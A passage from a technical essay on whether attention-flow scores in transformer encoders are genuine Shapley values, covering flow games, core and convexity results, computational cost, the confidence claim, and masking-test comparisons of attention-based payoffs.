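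Azarkhalili and Libbrecht then prove that each token's outflow in the selected flow is its Shapley value. This follows from how they define the payoff, which is again additive, so the proof would work for any other way of choosing a flow. The barrier makes the scores reproducible but isn't needed for the Shapley property.

### Recomputing the flow for every coalition

In the recomputed flow game, a coalition's payoff depends on how its members' routes interact. In the running example, tokens 1, 2 and 3 have payoffs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 on their own. Tokens 2 and 3 together have a payoff of 0.8, and every other coalition has a payoff of 1.0. The table shows how much each token adds to the payoff for each order in which the tokens can join.

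| Order of joining | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.483 | 0.233 | 0.283 |

Each row is also a possible joint maximum flow, in which the tokens that join first use as much capacity as they can and later ones use what is left. The Shapley values are the average of these flows, so they also describe a maximum flow.

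This is true in general. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) shows that a maximum flow into a set of sinks is submodular, meaning that a sink adds less when more sinks are already open. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) uses a flow network to illustrate the base polytope of a submodular function, which in that case is the set of all maximum flows. The Shapley values always lie in this set. The recomputed flow game is therefore another way to choose one joint flow, with the clear rationale that it gives every order of priority equal weight.

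The next table compares the methods on the running example. The barrier scores are the limit for small μ, without the super-sink edges.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flow | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Joint flow, log barrier | 0.449 | 0.261 | 0.290 |
| Recomputed flow game | 0.483 | 0.233 | 0.283 |
| Attention rollout | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

In the recomputed game, where v(S) is the flow that coalition S could carry by itself, the Shapley values are close to the barrier scores but not equal to them. The network with tokens A and B shows the same mismatch. A adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, while B adds 0.2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, compared with barrier scores of 0.375 and 0.125.

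Saturation also affects the recomputed game. In the earlier network with ten tokens and four layers, any single token could carry the full flow of 1, even when the output position gave token 5 eleven times as much raw attention as any other. Every non-empty coalition therefore has a payoff of 1, and the first token to join is credited with all of it. Each token is equally likely to join first, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1. These are the exact Shapley values of a well-defined game, but they contain no information about which tokens the output position attends to.

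### What is known about flow games

Kalai and Zemel (1982) introduced a class of games based on maximum flow in *Totally Balanced Games and Games of Flow*. Players own the edges of a network, and a coalition's payoff is the largest flow that its own edges can carry. The core of a game is the set of ways to divide the total payoff that give every coalition at least what it could earn alone. The paper's main result is that the core of these games is never empty, even if some players leave.

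The recomputed flow game lacks this guarantee because each token controls only its own connection to the sink, and every coalition can use the rest of the network, including the attention edges. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* by Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) covers similar games, which mix private edges with public ones that anyone may use. Their algorithms assume that every edge has a capacity of 1, so they don't apply directly to attention weights, but in reviewing earlier work they note that public edges can leave the core empty. The core is empty in the running example because the three tokens could send 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 alone, so a division in the core would have to hand out at least 1.9, and only 1.0 is available.

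The same sum provides a check on the 2021 proof, which assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. If the flow is recomputed for each coalition, this assumption holds only when the tokens' separate flow scores add up to exactly the joint flow. In an encoder with several tokens and at least two layers, they always add up to more. Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so a flow that carries only one token's rollout share leaves spare capacity on every edge. Each token's separate score is therefore higher than its rollout share, and the rollout shares already add up to the joint flow of 1. So tokens compete for capacity in every such model, and Metzger and colleagues' counterexample is the normal case.

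The choice of players matters as much as the payoff. In a second paper, *Generalized Network Problems Yielding Totally Balanced Games* (1982), Kalai and Zemel cite a result by Guillermo Owen that links the core to the dual of an optimisation problem. For maximum flow, the dual is finding a minimum cut. One division in the core therefore gives each edge in a minimum cut its capacity and the other edges nothing. If every edge of the running example were a player, this rule would give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three edges at the output position and nothing to the edges at the input tokens, although the network and its maximum flow are unchanged.

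In such a game, the Shapley value may not belong to the core. It always does in a convex game, where players add more to larger coalitions. Xiao, Zhang and Fang (2026) proved in *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* that a game with one edge per player is convex only if all paths from source to sink can carry their full capacities at the same time. The capacities of the nine paths in the running example add up to 1.9, but together the paths can carry only 1, so the game is not convex.

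### The cost of exact values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky present attention flow as a rare case in which exact Shapley values take little computation. This is because the payoff is additive, so a token contributes the same amount to every coalition it joins. In the game that recomputes the flow for each coalition, a token's contribution varies, so calculating its Shapley value from the definition requires the payoff of every coalition.

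A sentence of 14 tokens has 16,384 coalitions. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured 2.3 seconds per flow for a sentence of that length, so computing a flow for every coalition would take about ten and a half hours. Ali and colleagues measured 0.024 seconds per prediction, and at that rate running the model itself on every coalition would take under seven minutes. The machines and models differed, and faster flow software would narrow the gap. Still, with the tools used so far, exact Shapley values may be quicker to compute for the model's output than for its attention graph.

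A clever algorithm might avoid checking every coalition, but results for similar games are discouraging. In *Shapley Meets Shapley*, Aziz and de Keijzer (2013) studied matching games, in which a coalition's payoff is the value of the best pairing of its members. They proved that computing exact Shapley values in these games is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast solution. They also found a fast randomized method that approximates the values as closely as the user wants. They did not study flow games, so these results don't settle the question for attention graphs.

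Random sampling also works for the recomputed flow game. A program can open the tokens one at a time in a random order and record how much the flow rises at each step. Opening a token never invalidates the flow already found, so the program can extend that flow rather than start again. Each order therefore takes roughly as much work as one joint flow. Each contribution lies between 0 and 1, so after 1,000 orders the standard error of a score is at most 0.016, which is accurate enough for a short sentence. But in a text of 128 tokens the average score is 0.008, and the standard error for a token with that score could be as much as a third of it.

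### Does total flow measure confidence?

The payoff in the 2021 paper is the total flow through a layer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that this total reflects the model's confidence, though not whether the prediction is correct. They give no argument or experiment to support this claim, and it is false for a single output position. The attention weights of that position add up to 1, and the rest of the network can always carry this amount, as the rollout flow shows. The total is therefore 1 for every text, whatever the model predicts.

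In Metzger and colleagues' three sentences about John the killer, for example, the probability of the preferred label ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, but the joint flow for the CLS position is 1 in every case, so the payoff can't reflect the model's confidence.

If the flow starts from all top-layer positions, the total can vary, but it measures how widely attention spreads. Suppose a text has ten tokens and there is no residual term. If every position spreads its attention evenly, the total flow is 10. If every top-layer position attends only to position 1 in the layer below, the total is 1, because position 1 can pass on no more than that. Either pattern could occur with a confident or an uncertain prediction. Total flow and confidence might be correlated in trained models, but that would need testing.

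Capacities built from gradients do depend on the output, but a gradient measures sensitivity, which can fall as confidence rises. In a two-class model, the probability p changes with the score behind it at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If the gradients are those of the probability, total flow could therefore fall as the model becomes more certain.

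### What a flow of zero means

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give one example of what the Shapley property would let a researcher conclude. If a token has nonzero flow in layer k − 1 but zero flow in layer k, they infer from the null-player axiom that the model had extracted all of the token's information about the label before layer k.

The axiom states that a player who never changes the payoff has a value of zero. The converse doesn't hold in general, because a player could help some coalitions and harm others, and its contributions could average out to zero. It does hold for flow payoffs, because opening another token never reduces the flow. A Shapley value of zero in the recomputed game therefore means that the token contributes no flow to any coalition.

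But this almost never happens in an encoder. Because every attention weight is positive, a route leads from the output position to every position in every lower layer. Only the top-layer positions other than the output position have zero flow, because the classifier doesn't use their vectors. In every text, the pattern that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe appears at all of these positions, so it can't reveal anything about a particular token.

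A single joint flow can also give zero to a position below the top layer, as one did to token 3 in the running example, but only because of the route the algorithm happened to choose. The log barrier removes these accidental zeros, so the inference can't be drawn there.

Even a true zero would mean only that the attention graph has no route from the token's position to the output. It would not show that the model had extracted the token's information, because the model might never have used it. The information could also still be at that position, since Brunner and colleagues found that a position's final vector in BERT usually still identifies its token. To find out whether earlier layers had used the information, a researcher would have to change it in those layers and see whether the prediction changes.

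### Payoffs based on the model's output

Machine learning researchers more commonly take the payoff from the model's output on partly blanked-out texts, as in the "really good" example. A token that never affects the output then has a Shapley value of zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use such a token in their introduction to explain why the guarantee is attractive.

Attention flow doesn't provide that guarantee. Suppose someone replaces a model's final classifier with one that always returns "positive" with a probability of 0.9. The attention weights don't change, so neither do the flow scores, whether they come from separate flows, the barrier or the recomputed game. Yet no token affects the prediction any more, and every Shapley value in the output-based game is zero. If the capacities are built from gradients, the flow scores also become zero, because all the gradients do.

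Azarkhalili and Libbrecht note that researchers have proposed various payoff functions, which give different importance scores. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) built a payoff from attention between tokens because they wanted one that takes less computation than running the model repeatedly. They used the same attention-times-gradient values as AGF, but averaged them over layers instead of linking them into a flow network.

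Eggen and colleagues defined three payoffs from these values:

- **From CLS:** the sum of the values from CLS to the coalition's members.
- **Mutual:** the sum of the values between members, in both directions.
- **Maximum mutual:** the same sum, but with only the larger of the two directions for each pair.

In the two mutual games, a token alone in a coalition gets its value on itself. Eggen and colleagues describe these as different games with different assumptions about the model, which approximate the original, output-based game. They note that the first is a plain sum, so the Shapley formula returns the same values that go into it. They also repeat the 2021 claim that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, but the version of this game that uses attention without gradients is a counterexample.

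They tested the scores on BERT models by masking tokens. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the model's output for a class after masking the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the model is given only those tokens, so lower is better. The table gives the results for SST-2 sentences of up to 15 tokens, which are short enough to compute exact Shapley values.

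| Payoff | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.301 | 0.101 |
| Attention times gradient, from CLS | 0.209 | 0.137 |
| Attention times gradient, mutual | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Attention times gradient, maximum mutual | 0.172 | 0.166 |
| Attention only, from CLS | 0.132 | 0.210 |
| Attention only, mutual | 0.102 | 0.256 |
| Attention only, maximum mutual | 0.102 | 0.251 |

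Every row contains exact Shapley values, so all seven sets of scores satisfy the same four axioms, but their comprehensiveness differs by a factor of three. The Shapley calculation seems to matter less than the values that go into it. Simply summing the attention-times-gradient values, without any game, gave 0.169 and 0.166, about the same as the two mutual games.

The payoff based on the model's output came first, which is unsurprising because both it and the test measure how the output responds to missing tokens. This advantage doesn't explain the differences among the attention-based payoffs as easily, since none of them uses masking.

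When an output-based game can't be computed exactly, a simpler payoff may do as well. On full IMDB reviews, Eggen and colleagues compared the CLS payoff with SHAP, a widely used method for estimating output-based Shapley values. The CLS payoff did better on comprehensiveness (0.236 against 0.178) and SHAP did better on sufficiency (0.179 against 0.208). The CLS scores needed only one run of the model and one gradient computation. The evidence that attention can supply a useful payoff comes from the masking tests, not from the axioms.

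### What the axioms still provide

The efficiency axiom is convenient because it means that attention flow scores add up to a known total. For a joint flow from one output position, that total is 1, so a score of 0.3 is 30% of the flow. When flows are computed separately, the total of their scores has no such meaning. Rollout scores also add up to 1, and they take less computation.

Shapley values can also score a group of tokens, such as a phrase, by treating it as a single player. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that there is no standard way to combine raw attention scores, because one token's usefulness may depend on another. In an additive game, the phrase's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, which is convenient but ignores this dependence.

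In the recomputed flow game, by contrast, grouping tokens changes the result. If tokens 1 and 2 form one player, that player can send 1.0 alone and adds 0.4 when it joins after token 3. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.7, while the individual values of tokens 1 and 2 add up to 0.717. The difference is small here, but a user who wants a phrase's Shapley value in this game has to treat the phrase as one player rather than add its tokens' values.

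Additivity lets a user add scores when the payoffs are added, but averaging two heads' attention weights does not average their maximum flows, as the earlier example showed. So a user who wants combined scores for several heads must choose whether to average the scores or the weights, and the axioms don't determine which is right.
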